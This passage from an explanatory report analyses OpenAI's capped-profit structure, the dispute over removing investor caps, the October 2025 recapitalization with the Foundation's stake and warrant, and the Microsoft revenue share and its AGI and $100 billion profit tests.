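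OpenAI's promise to put its mission ahead of investors also remained in force, and the Aestas agreement repeated it three months after Microsoft's investment. The company could still spend its profits on safety research instead of paying holders, but from 2025 that choice would have cost the nonprofit more. If OpenAI had spent $10 billion in profit on research just before an annual increase, its holders' unpaid caps would afterward have been $12 billion higher than if it had paid them the money. After four increases, the difference would have been almost $21 billion, all of which OpenAI would have had to pay before the nonprofit received its residual.

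## 2024 and 2025: The dispute over whether caps restrain investors

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Weiss cites a Reuters report that, as a condition of the investment, OpenAI had two years to change its structure and remove the cap on investors' returns. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) cites a New York Times report that the investment would turn into debt if OpenAI failed to restructure in time. OpenAI's plan to meet the condition started a dispute about whether the caps had ever restrained investors, and whether they were worth keeping if they hadn't.

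### OpenAI's case for ordinary shares

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI (2024) published a plan to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would exchange its claims for some of those shares and give up control of the business. OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back it but, with so much money at stake, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, but by 2025 it was talking about hundreds of billions, and perhaps trillions.

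OpenAI did not say in December 2024 what would happen to the caps, though Fortune (2024) pointed out that an ordinary corporate structure would probably change them. In a letter to employees on May 5, 2025, published by OpenAI (2025), Sam Altman wrote that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did in "a world of many great AGI companies." OpenAI would remove the caps and adopt "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock." After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it had also dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

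Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers gave California's attorney general more detail in their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They wrote that many potential investors had turned down recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer traditional, easy-to-understand shares. Meanwhile, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year, and Google $75 billion. The lawyers did not name any of the investors or separate the effect of the caps from that of other unusual features that might have put them off, such as OpenAI's right to reinvest all its profits and never pay investors.

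The investors' contracts are better evidence than the lawyers' account. OpenAI told a court that some investors could withdraw their funding commitments, or take their money back with interest, if it failed to simplify its capital structure.

Altman's argument about competition is hard to reconcile with what the investors demanded. If rivals had made enormous profits unlikely, few investors would reach their caps, and removing the caps would be worth little to them.

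The effect of a cap depends heavily on the chance of an enormous success. Suppose an investor puts in $1 billion, with a 69 percent chance of losing everything, a 30 percent chance of getting back $3 billion, and a 1 percent chance of getting back $100 billion. On average, the investor gets back $1.9 billion. A cap of 10 times the investment would reduce the $100 billion to $10 billion and the average to $1 billion, leaving no expected profit even though the cap applies in only 1 percent of cases.

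If competition cuts the chance of the $100 billion outcome to one in a thousand and makes a total loss more likely instead, the cap costs the investor $90 million on average, down from $900 million. Removing the cap would also cost the nonprofit only $90 million on average.

The investors' insistence suggests they still saw a real chance of enormous returns, or disliked the complexity more than the limit. If complexity had been the only problem, OpenAI could have offered every new investor the same simple cap.

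### The case for keeping the caps

Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter published that April by a group of legal scholars, AI researchers and nonprofit organizations, asked the two attorneys general to stop the December plan. The signatories included ten former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter focused mainly on the nonprofit's control of the business, but it listed the caps among six safeguards that the plan put at risk.

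The signatories' main argument for the caps concerned who would receive the most extreme gains from AGI. They warned that without the caps there would be "a massive reallocation of wealth from humanity at large" to shareholders. They quoted Altman's 2020 remark that AGI might capture nearly limitless value, which "is for sure not okay for one group of investors to have."

The other argument for caps is that they weaken the motive to put profit before safety. OpenAI had made this argument itself. Weiss quotes its website's explanation that the caps would encourage investors and employees to balance "commerciality with safety and sustainability." In May 2023 Altman told Congress that OpenAI's structure, including the caps, kept it focused on its mission. The signatories asked what had changed by September 2024 to turn these safeguards into obstacles.

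The argument depends on most people being willing to give up some money to protect others, but only up to a point. An investor might accept a $10 million loss to delay a dangerous product, but not a $1 billion loss. If a cap limits the investor's gain from an early release to $5 million, the investor can afford to support the delay.

The signatories accepted that OpenAI's structure put it at a competitive disadvantage, but replied that this was part of the design, and that a charity meant to make AGI benefit humanity does not exist to win market share. Winning would serve that purpose only if humanity were better off with OpenAI in the lead. They doubted that it would be, citing reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a release date and broken a promise to give its safety team 20 percent of its computing power.

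These reports also weaken the claim that caps make a company safer, because OpenAI's caps were in force at the time. The pressure might have been worse without the caps, but nobody can observe the same company with and without them.

The signatories asked the attorneys general to preserve the caps and to obtain OpenAI's internal estimates of how much profit would exceed them. After OpenAI revised its plan, a smaller group sent a follow-up in May, also titled Not for Private Gain (2025). They objected that ending the caps would transfer "potentially extraordinary future wealth and power" from the public to investors. But they gave priority to a legally enforceable duty to put the mission first, and even described a possible compromise in which OpenAI simplified its capital structure and kept that duty. They apparently relied on the duty more than the caps to control OpenAI's behavior.

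### Strategic investors and side dealings

Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, doubts that caps change investors' behavior much. A cap restrains an investor only if the investor cares mainly about financial returns and earns them mainly through the capped claim. Weiss argues that neither is a safe assumption for the technology companies that finance much of the AI industry.

Deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7 percent of investment in generative AI startups in 2023, according to industry data that Weiss cites. These investors often want early access to technology, new customers for their own products, or a closer look at a market before they enter it. In a survey of 79 corporate venture units, only 11 percent ranked financial returns above such strategic goals.

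Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each hired an AI startup's employees and licensed its technology without buying the company. Amazon made its deal with Adept, Google with Character.AI and Microsoft with Inflection. The startups used the license fees to repay their investors. A cap on returns from shares in the startups would not have limited what the larger companies gained from the people and the technology.

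Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI fits much of this description. Microsoft sold computing to OpenAI. Feldman and colleagues describe how it also had a license to OpenAI's technology, which it built into its own products and sold to other businesses through its Azure cloud service. If OpenAI spent another $10 billion on Azure and Microsoft kept 30 percent of it as profit, Microsoft would earn $3 billion, even if its capped claim had already paid out in full. If OpenAI delayed a model for a year of safety testing, Microsoft would lose a year of sales from products that use the model, and the cap would not reduce that loss.

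But Microsoft also cared about its capped return. It negotiated a cap that would rise by 20 percent a year, which would have been pointless if it had wanted only technology and customers. Weiss's argument therefore shows that Microsoft had some motives the cap did not cover, not that it would have ignored the cap.

Strategic interests can also favor safety. If Microsoft sells a model to its own customers and the model causes harm, Microsoft may lose those customers and face lawsuits. This gives it a reason to want careful testing, while a purely financial investor might not have that reason. At the time of the open letter, the license also excluded AGI, which restricted Microsoft's strategic gains in a way that a cap on investment returns could not.

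Individuals can also profit outside a cap. Weiss cites reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which Altman had interests, including the fusion energy company Helion and the online forum Reddit. Weiss argues that such deals weaken a cap even when the price is fair, whereas the usual concern is that the company overpays.

Suppose a shareholder can receive at most $10 million from an AI company but also owns 10 percent of its electricity supplier. If the AI company buys $1 billion of electricity at the market price and the supplier makes a $200 million profit on the sale, the shareholder's part is $20 million, twice the cap. The shareholder therefore has a strong reason to want the AI company to use more electricity, regardless of the effect on safety.

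### How a cap changes an investor's appetite for risk

Even an investor who cares only about the capped claim may not respond to the cap as its designers hoped. Weiss illustrates this with an imaginary AI startup that two investors own equally. The company is worth $100 million, and its managers want to add a safety feature to its product.

Leaving the product alone is financially safe, because the company stays worth $100 million. Adding the feature has a 50 percent chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, for example by preventing lawsuits, and a 50 percent chance of lowering it to $90 million, because the feature costs more than it saves. On average, the company gains $5 million by adding the feature, which makes the public safer whether the company's value rises or falls.

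The table shows what the owner of half the company would receive under different caps.

| Investor's cap | Without the feature | Feature pays off | Feature loses money | Average with the feature | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $50 million | $60 million | $45 million | $52.5 million | +$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $60 million | $45 million | $52.5 million | +$2.5 million |
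| $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | $47.5 million | −$2.5 million |
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |

The investor with a $500 million cap supports the feature for financial reasons alone, like the uncapped investor.

The investor with a $50 million cap has already reached the cap, so it gains nothing if the feature pays off but loses $5 million if the feature fails. It will oppose the feature unless it values the public's safety at more than $2.5 million.

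With a $5 million cap, the investor receives the same amount whatever happens, so even a slight concern for the public is enough to win its support. A cap works best as a safeguard in this case, but few investors would agree to one so far below the value of their stake.

The same numbers can also support the case for a cap. Suppose the gamble is a rushed product release that endangers the public, with the same chances of raising or lowering the company's value. The uncapped investor has a financial reason to support the release, while the one with a $50 million cap has a financial reason to oppose it. The capped investor's caution protects the public only if the dangerous choice is also the financially risky one.

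The cap also changes the nonprofit's incentives. If the investor's cap is $50 million, the nonprofit receives $10 million from the investor's half of the company if the gamble succeeds, and nothing if it fails or is not taken. The nonprofit therefore gains $5 million on average by gambling, more than anyone else. This financial incentive helps when the gamble is a safety feature, but when it is a dangerous release, only the directors' duty to the mission gives them a reason to refuse.

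Weiss assumes that each investor can veto the safety feature. Microsoft's known approval rights from 2019 covered decisions such as mergers and payouts, so Microsoft may not have been able to block safety work directly. It could still have pressured OpenAI, which depended on it for money and computing. Weiss also argues that such dependence can matter more than formal voting rights.

Critics had doubted since 2019 that OpenAI's caps were low enough to restrain anyone. Elon Musk made a related point at the 2026 trial, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). When OpenAI's lawyer reminded him of his earlier testimony that OpenAI would not break its agreements to remain a nonprofit as long as it capped investors' profits, Musk replied that it "depends on how high the cap is."

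By the time OpenAI announced its plan, Microsoft's cap was within reach. If OpenAI had paid out its entire October 2024 valuation under the 2023 waterfall, Microsoft would have received about $81 billion of its $92 billion maximum. At the $300 billion valuation of early 2025, it would have reached the cap even after the first annual increase. These estimates treat an uncertain valuation as cash and ignore financial claims OpenAI sold after 2023, but they put Microsoft much closer to the third row of the table than to the second. Weiss also acknowledges that if investors pressed OpenAI to remove the caps, the caps were probably low enough to matter.

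A cap this close should have made Microsoft more cautious about OpenAI's value, but its other income could outweigh that effect. If a risky project lowered Microsoft's average capped payout by $2.5 billion but brought in $3 billion of cloud profit, Microsoft would still gain $500 million by supporting it.

### Who receives the money

OpenAI intended its caps to change how investors behaved and to share the gains from AGI. Weiss's objections mainly concern the first purpose. A cap can still redistribute a great deal of money even if it never affects an investor's decisions.

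The $500 million cap did not change how the investor voted, but it could still send some of the gains to the nonprofit. Suppose the company later becomes far more successful than anyone expected and sells for $2 billion. The investor's half would be $1 billion, but the cap limits the investor to $500 million, and the nonprofit receives the other $500 million.

OpenAI's best answer is that the nonprofit's residual is worth little if the caps prevent the company from raising money. Weiss gives reasons to take this seriously. Venture funds depend on a few very large successes, so they may refuse a capped investment. Employees may prefer uncapped shares at a competitor or demand higher salaries, which leaves less money for research. A startup with famous founders can persuade investors to accept unusual terms, as OpenAI did in 2019, but its bargaining position weakened as it needed more money.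 The 2024 funding round supports this account, because OpenAI raised $6.6 billion while the caps were still in place, but from investors who expected it to remove them.

OpenAI told California's attorney general that ordinary shares would also give the nonprofit "more immediate access to capital." The nonprofit could sell shares when it needed money, but it would have had to wait for its residual.

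Whether the exchange was fair therefore depended on how much the residual was worth and how many shares the nonprofit received for it. Outsiders could not make that comparison when OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The following month, Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) said the campaigners could not fully assess the nonprofit's stake because OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its caps.

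Side dealings strengthen the case for disclosure. If Microsoft can earn billions outside its capped claim, the public needs to know the terms of its cloud contract, technology license and revenue share as well as its cap. Weiss reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite side of the dispute. Weiss takes no position on OpenAI's restructuring but urges regulators to look past a company's formal structure and find out where control and money go.

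The April signatories had asked about some of these interests, including any indirect gains for directors and Microsoft's future rights to AGI, but not about what Microsoft earned from selling computing to OpenAI. A stricter contract could have counted those profits toward Microsoft's cap, but the two companies would first have had to agree on how much of Azure's profit came from OpenAI.

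## October 2025: Ordinary shares replace the caps

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed its recapitalization. Investors, employees and the nonprofit exchanged their old claims for ordinary shares in a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The new shares have no cap on returns. Nolan (2025) reported in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that the exchange also released money that SoftBank, Thrive and other investors had promised on the condition that OpenAI restructure.

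OpenAI published each group's share at closing. The last column below estimates the effect of a later funding round.

| Holder | Share in October 2025 | Value at $500 billion | Estimated share after the 2026 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | 22% |
| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion | 23% |
| Employees, former employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | 55% |

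In early 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If the investors received only new shares, they own about 14 percent of the company, and every earlier holder's percentage has shrunk by about a seventh. The Foundation's stake kept its value of about $190 billion, going from 26 percent of a company worth $730 billion before the round to 22 percent of one worth $852 billion afterward.

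An anonymous *Leaked Cap Table* (2026) gives higher figures, 25.8 percent for the Foundation and almost 27 percent for Microsoft. Parameter reported that its compiler apparently worked from public filings and private share sales. Its figures are hard to reconcile with $122 billion of new shares unless both holders had some protection against dilution, so the lower estimates are more plausible. The Foundation's percentage could fall again. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a possible transfer that would reduce it to about 21 percent if OpenAI issued new shares for it.

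### The warrant

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a price fixed in advance. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of almost 17 percent a year. The further the share price is above the fixed price when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets.

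Suppose a share cost $100 in October 2025 and the warrant covers 100 million shares at a set price of $1,000 each. If a share costs $900 in 2040, the warrant is worthless. At $1,500, the Foundation gains $500 on each share, or $50 billion in total, which OpenAI could pay by handing over about 33 million shares. At $3,000, the gain is $200 billion, or about 67 million shares.

The condition depends on the share price, not on OpenAI's total value. If OpenAI issued no new shares, a tenfold rise from $500 billion would make it worth $5 trillion. If it increased the number of shares by half, it would have to be worth $7.5 trillion for the share price to rise tenfold.

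OpenAI's explanation of the warrant leaves out the set price in dollars and the number of shares. It also doesn't cover whether the Foundation must pay cash, or what happens if another company buys OpenAI before 2040. An outsider therefore cannot calculate what the Foundation would receive at any given share price.

At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. Those rights are presumably the warrant.

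The Black–Scholes formula, a standard way to price such rights, can give a rough estimate of how much of the company a warrant worth $26.8 billion would cover. The estimate depends heavily on how much the share price is likely to fluctuate. If the price typically moves by 60 percent a year and the interest rate is 4 percent, the right to buy a share in 15 years at ten times today's price is worth about half of today's price, because the share price might rise far more than tenfold. The warrant would then cover shares equal to about 10 percent of the company. If the price typically moves by 40 percent a year, the right is worth only a fifth of today's price, and the warrant would have to cover about 24 percent of the company.

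### What the attorneys general obtained

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed OpenAI's plans for more than a year and hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, as an independent financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a separate agreement with OpenAI. Both accepted the recapitalization in return for commitments, mostly about control and safety.

The Foundation can appoint the for-profit's directors because it holds a special class of stock, called Class N. It keeps that power as long as it holds the stock, however small its financial stake becomes. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or sell material assets.

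The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend meetings of the for-profit's board but is not a member. A second Foundation director had to give up their seat on that board within a year.

The commitments also have some financial value. OpenAI Group must provide, for free, the models, research and staff that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. OpenAI must notify California 21 days before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. California can hire experts to review any such change at the Foundation's expense.

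Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory," because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Its board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after employees and investors protested. The episode supports Weissman's doubt about how much formal control matters when a company depends on its staff and investors.

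The two offices disclosed much less about the price. Jennings said she wanted the nonprofit to be treated fairly in financial terms, but the Delaware Department of Justice announcement contains no valuation and omits Moelis's conclusions, the 26 percent stake and the warrant.

California's agreement doesn't mention them either, and it doesn't value the old claim. Bonta agreed not to object, partly on the basis that the exchange was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The agreement doesn't identify who reached that judgment or how. California relied solely on information and assurances from OpenAI, and its promise not to object holds only if OpenAI disclosed all material facts. If OpenAI didn't, California might have grounds to reopen the matter.

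The 21-day notice requirement also does not apply when OpenAI issues ordinary shares that dilute the Foundation's stake or changes the warrant. The state therefore gets more warning of threats to the Foundation's control than to its financial interest.

### Other figures for what the nonprofit owned

The other public figures that might substitute for the missing valuation don't measure the OpenAI Foundation's old claim on OpenAI's future profits. The Foundation's tax return reported net assets of about $14 million at the end of 2024. Ten months later the Foundation received shares worth $130 billion, so the return had clearly not recorded the claim at anything like its market value.

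At the other extreme, more than 50 organizations asked California in April 2025 to protect "up to $300 billion" in charitable assets, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. That was OpenAI's entire valuation. If OpenAI had paid out that amount under the 2023 waterfall, before any annual increases, the nonprofit would have received only about $31 billion.

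In February 2025, Elon Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI an offer to buy all of the nonprofit's assets (Toberoff, 2025). News organizations reported the price as $97.4 billion, about 62 percent of OpenAI's most recent valuation at the time, $157 billion. The Foundation's 26 percent is much lower, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because the offer included control of OpenAI, which the Foundation kept in October. Musk also had a competing AI company, which gave him his own reasons to pay for control.

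OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show a $41.55 billion loss from changes in the value of "convertible interests and warrant liability." Quartz (2026) linked this loss to the restructuring. Such a loss arises when claims that others hold on a company become more valuable, and it does not require the company to pay cash. The figure does not measure what the nonprofit gave up.

### The old and new claims at $500 billion

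Before any annual increases, the nonprofit would have received $231 billion if OpenAI had paid out $500 billion under the 2023 terms. That amount is its own $6 billion target plus everything above the $275 billion total.

The table applies the 20 percent annual increase to every holder and keeps OpenAI's value at $500 billion.

| Annual increases before the payout | All target amounts | Nonprofit under the old terms | Foundation's 26% stake |
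|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $275 billion | $231 billion | $130 billion |
| 1 | $330 billion | $177 billion | $130 billion |
| 2 | $396 billion | $113 billion | $130 billion |
| 3 | $475 billion | $35 billion | $130 billion |
| 4 | $570 billion | At most $13 billion | $130 billion |

The increases started in 2025, so the second row is probably closest to the position that October. On that basis, the nonprofit gave up $177 billion for $130 billion in shares and a warrant. Microsoft's capped claim would have paid $110 billion, and its new shares were worth $135 billion. The other holders went from $212 billion to $235 billion, although the second figure includes investors who joined after 2023.

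The warrant, valued at $26.8 billion at year-end, would reduce the nonprofit's apparent loss from $47 billion to about $20 billion. The right to free models, research and staff would reduce it further, but nobody has published a value for that right.

### Assumptions that reverse the result

The $275 billion total excludes the claims of investors who joined after 2023. OpenAI (2025) said in its announcement of the new Microsoft agreement that Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5 percent, instead of about 27 percent, without the recent funding rounds. This implies that the investors in those rounds held about 17 percent of the company, worth roughly $85 billion.

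If OpenAI had to pay them that amount before paying the nonprofit, the nonprofit's $177 billion would fall to about $93 billion. Its new shares would then be worth $37 billion more than its old claim, even without the warrant. The $85 billion may be too high, however, because if OpenAI had failed to restructure, some of these investors could have asked for their money back with interest, which would have cost OpenAI less.

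The shares also compare better with the old claim the longer OpenAI takes to become profitable. A valuation of $500 billion is an estimate of what future profits are worth today, not money that OpenAI could distribute. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* puts OpenAI's 2025 operating loss at $20.92 billion. If OpenAI needed several years to become profitable, the unpaid caps would keep rising. With the valuation held at $500 billion, the shares would be worth more than the old claim after just two increases.

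Uncertainty about OpenAI's future has the opposite effect. Suppose OpenAI has an even chance of being worth $1 trillion or nothing, which averages to $500 billion. After one increase, the old terms would give the nonprofit $677 billion if OpenAI succeeded and nothing if it failed, or about $339 billion on average. Its 26 percent stake would still average $130 billion. Under the old terms, the nonprofit receives all of the gain above the caps if the company succeeds, while the capped holders bear much of the loss if it fails. The table's figure for a $500 billion valuation therefore understates what the residual was worth.

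This is the best financial argument that the nonprofit should have received more than half of the company, as Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, believes. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* summarizes his reasoning that the nonprofit was selling a claim that would be worth trillions if AGI went well. The table alone would not justify more than half, since its most favorable row gives the nonprofit only 46 percent.

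OpenAI's strongest reply is that the company might not have been worth $500 billion under the old terms. Recent investors paid that price for claims they expected to become ordinary shares. If they had withdrawn and OpenAI had fallen behind its competitors, the nonprofit would have kept its residual in a less valuable company. After one annual increase in the caps, the old terms would have paid the nonprofit more than 26 percent of the company only if OpenAI was worth more than $436 billion, which is 13 percent below $500 billion.

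### A richer charity or a smaller claim on success

Announcing the deal, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, argued that the Foundation's shares would gain value as the business did, Fortune reported. Under the old waterfall, the nonprofit could expect little until OpenAI had paid out hundreds of billions of dollars to others, but it now benefits from any growth.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reported that the Foundation was the largest nonprofit in the United States by January 2026. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and to what OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls AI resilience, meaning practical work to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. It would have to sell about a fifth of its October 2025 stake to spend that much, unless it found the money elsewhere. Its grants for 2025 totaled about $41 million and went to more than 200 organizations. It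 had held the shares for only two months of that year, so this total is weak evidence of whether it will meet the $25 billion commitment.

Critics argue that a large endowment does not make up for losing the residual. OpenAI had pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purpose, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had previously held "the bulk of the profit interests." That is correct only if OpenAI becomes so profitable that its lifetime payouts reach the threshold at which the nonprofit would have received most of the money.

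Both sides' arguments are clearer over a longer period. The next table assumes that OpenAI pays holders nothing before October 2040, by which time the old caps would have risen 16 times to about $5.1 trillion. It ignores later investors and dilution.

| OpenAI's value in October 2040 | Annual growth from $500 billion | Nonprofit under the old terms | Foundation's 26% stake, without the warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
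| $2 trillion | 9.7% | At most $0.1 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| $5 trillion | 16.6% | At most $0.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | 22.1% | $5.0 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In the first two rows, the public is much better off with the shares. In the third, the Foundation gives up $2.4 trillion before counting the warrant. At $10 trillion, the share price would be 20 times its starting level and twice the warrant's set price, so the Foundation would gain half the value of the shares the warrant covers. If the warrant covers between 10 and 24 percent of the company, that gain would be between $0.5 trillion and $1.2 trillion. The Foundation would still have over $1 trillion less than the old terms would have paid.

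The old terms would have looked much better if OpenAI had paid capped holders in full soon after the first increase. Their claims would then have ended, and the nonprofit would have received all later profits. In 2025, however, OpenAI was losing money and needed more from investors, so full payment would probably have been many years away.

The recapitalization gave the Foundation more money if OpenAI does moderately well, and less if OpenAI far outgrows the caps. In 2019 OpenAI had presented the caps as a way to share the gains from that larger success. Taylor does not answer the critics' objection in his account, because a stake that grows with the company can still be worth much less than a right to everything above a limit. But the critics' case depends on OpenAI either growing faster than the caps or paying them off early, and neither was certain.

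### What the Foundation now has reason to want

Suppose delaying a model for more safety testing would reduce OpenAI's value by $10 billion. With a 26 percent stake, the Foundation would lose $2.6 billion. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have lost the full $10 billion if OpenAI's value was well above the total caps, but only a few hundred million dollars if the value was far below them. The exchange therefore gives the Foundation a stronger financial interest in ordinary commercial success, but a weaker one in growth beyond the old caps.

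Holding shares also gives the nonprofit less reason to gamble. Under the old terms, if its residual was close to zero, it could gain a great deal from a risky plan and had little to lose. As a shareholder, it gains or loses 26 cents of every dollar that a plan makes or loses.

The warrant restores some of that reason as 2040 approaches. Suppose the share price has reached nine times its original level shortly before the warrant expires, and OpenAI is considering a launch that is equally likely to raise it to 12 times or reduce it to six. The average is still nine, so an ordinary shareholder can expect no gain from the launch. The Foundation's warrant would be worthless without the launch but valuable if it succeeded.

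Directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions. Because the Foundation is a shareholder, this rule limits how far these incentives may influence them. A $2.6 billion cost to the Foundation would not be a proper reason for a director to reject a delay.

The line is less clear when directors count the Foundation's grants as part of the mission. Taylor wrote that both the business and the Foundation would advance the mission. A director who accepts that view could argue that delaying a product harms the mission by leaving less money for curing diseases. California's agreement does not specify whether directors may weigh charitable spending when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

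## 2023 to 2026: The revenue share, from an AGI end date to a fixed total

In April 2026, six months after the recapitalization removed the limit on what Microsoft could earn from its stake in OpenAI, the two companies capped the total OpenAI would pay Microsoft under their revenue-sharing agreement. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20 percent of its sales, even though it loses billions of dollars a year. Before April these payments had no fixed total, and under the October 2025 terms they would stop once OpenAI reached AGI, so a great deal of money depended on the judgment of whether it had done so.

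### Payments in both directions

By December 2024, news reports had put the rate at 20 percent. Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* (2024), a summary of an article in The Information, listed the revenue share among the terms Sam Altman was renegotiating. OpenAI was projecting $4 billion in revenue for that year, which would mean a payment of $800 million. Its leaked accounts for 2025 imply revenue of about $13 billion and a payment of about $2.6 billion. Its operating loss that year was almost $21 billion.

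Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue from deals with other cloud providers. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to offer Frontier, its platform for managing teams of AI agents, through Amazon's cloud, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026). OpenAI's *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (2026) said that the revenue share "has always included sharing revenue from partnerships between OpenAI and other cloud providers," which the October 2025 announcement had not mentioned.

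The statement doesn't define revenue, which matters when another company makes the sale. If a customer pays Amazon $100 million for an OpenAI product and Amazon passes on $70 million, Microsoft would receive $20 million if the share applies to the customer's whole payment, or $14 million if it applies only to what reaches OpenAI.

Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models to its own customers, also paid OpenAI a share of revenue. PPC Land (2026) describes this share as part of the original commercial arrangement. OpenAI confirmed the payments in April 2026, when it announced that Microsoft would stop making them. The announcement did not state the rate or which sales it applied to.

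Without the rate Microsoft paid OpenAI on sales of its models, an outsider cannot work out the partnership's net cost to OpenAI. If OpenAI had $10 billion in sales, it owed Microsoft $2 billion. If Microsoft sold $5 billion worth of OpenAI's models and paid 10 percent, OpenAI got $500 million back, for a net cost of $1.5 billion. At 20 percent, it got $1 billion back, for a net cost of $1 billion.

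The companies' announcements in October 2025, February 2026 and April 2026 did not give a percentage for either payment. The April announcement said that OpenAI would keep paying "at the same percentage." Quartz cited a CNBC source who confirmed that this meant 20 percent.

### AGI as the limit of Microsoft's rights

OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft covered only technology that fell short of AGI. Greg Brockman told Fortune that licensing some of this technology would fund OpenAI's work on AGI, and that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular system.

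OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the Musk trial. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable ..." This definition closely follows the one in OpenAI's public charter.

The definition of AGI works better as a statement of purpose than as a contract term. *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a column in The Daily Star, points out that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define. It also raises the question of whether anyone could measure such a system's performance before businesses used it, or while legal and ethical concerns slowed its use. Two honest experts could test the same model and disagree about whether it met the definition.

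OpenAI stated on its website, as quoted by Fortune (2024), that its nonprofit's board "determines when we've attained AGI" and that Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms applied only to pre-AGI technology.

It is unclear what this meant for the revenue share. Suppose OpenAI declared AGI and then sold $50 billion worth of the new system and $50 billion worth of older models. OpenAI would still owe Microsoft $10 billion on the older models if the exclusion covered only the new system, but nothing if reaching AGI ended the whole arrangement.

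OpenAI stood to gain money if its own board declared that it had built AGI, and Microsoft stood to lose both money and technology. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to put the mission first, but they also oversaw a company that was short of cash. A declaration would still have been risky, because Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's money and computing in those years and could have gone to court over what "most economically valuable work" meant. A board that believed OpenAI had built AGI might therefore have avoided saying so.

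### The $100 billion test

Microsoft and OpenAI added a financial test for AGI in an unpublished 2023 agreement. The Information described the test in December 2024, using documents that OpenAI had given to investors. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to the documents.

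The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the new test as an addition to the old one, so a system would have to outperform humans at most valuable work and also be capable of earning the money.

The trial evidence makes the $100 billion figure plausible. Microsoft's $92 billion cap and the other 2019 investors' caps of about $18 billion add up to about $110 billion, close to the reported amount and far below the $275 billion total for all holders. The test therefore seems to have covered Microsoft and the first investors, but not employees or later investors.

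Reports differ on whose profits had to reach $100 billion. Slashdot's summary refers to profits generated by OpenAI's systems, while the passage Willison quotes refers to profits that early investors could receive. The second threshold is much harder to reach because other holders would have received part of every distribution. OpenAI would have had to pay out about $178 billion for Microsoft alone to collect its $92 billion under the 2023 waterfall.

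The AGI threshold may also have been rising. If it followed the caps, four annual increases would have raised Microsoft's part of it to about $191 billion, and OpenAI would have had to increase its profits every year to stay equally close to the threshold.

A profit test is easier to check than a comparison with human workers, but it doesn't directly measure what a system can do. If OpenAI built a system that could do most jobs and competitors offered similar systems at low prices, OpenAI might never be able to earn $100 billion, and under the contract it would not have reached AGI. The word "ability" was also open to dispute, because OpenAI could try to meet the test with a forecast rather than actual profits. The Decoder reported that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

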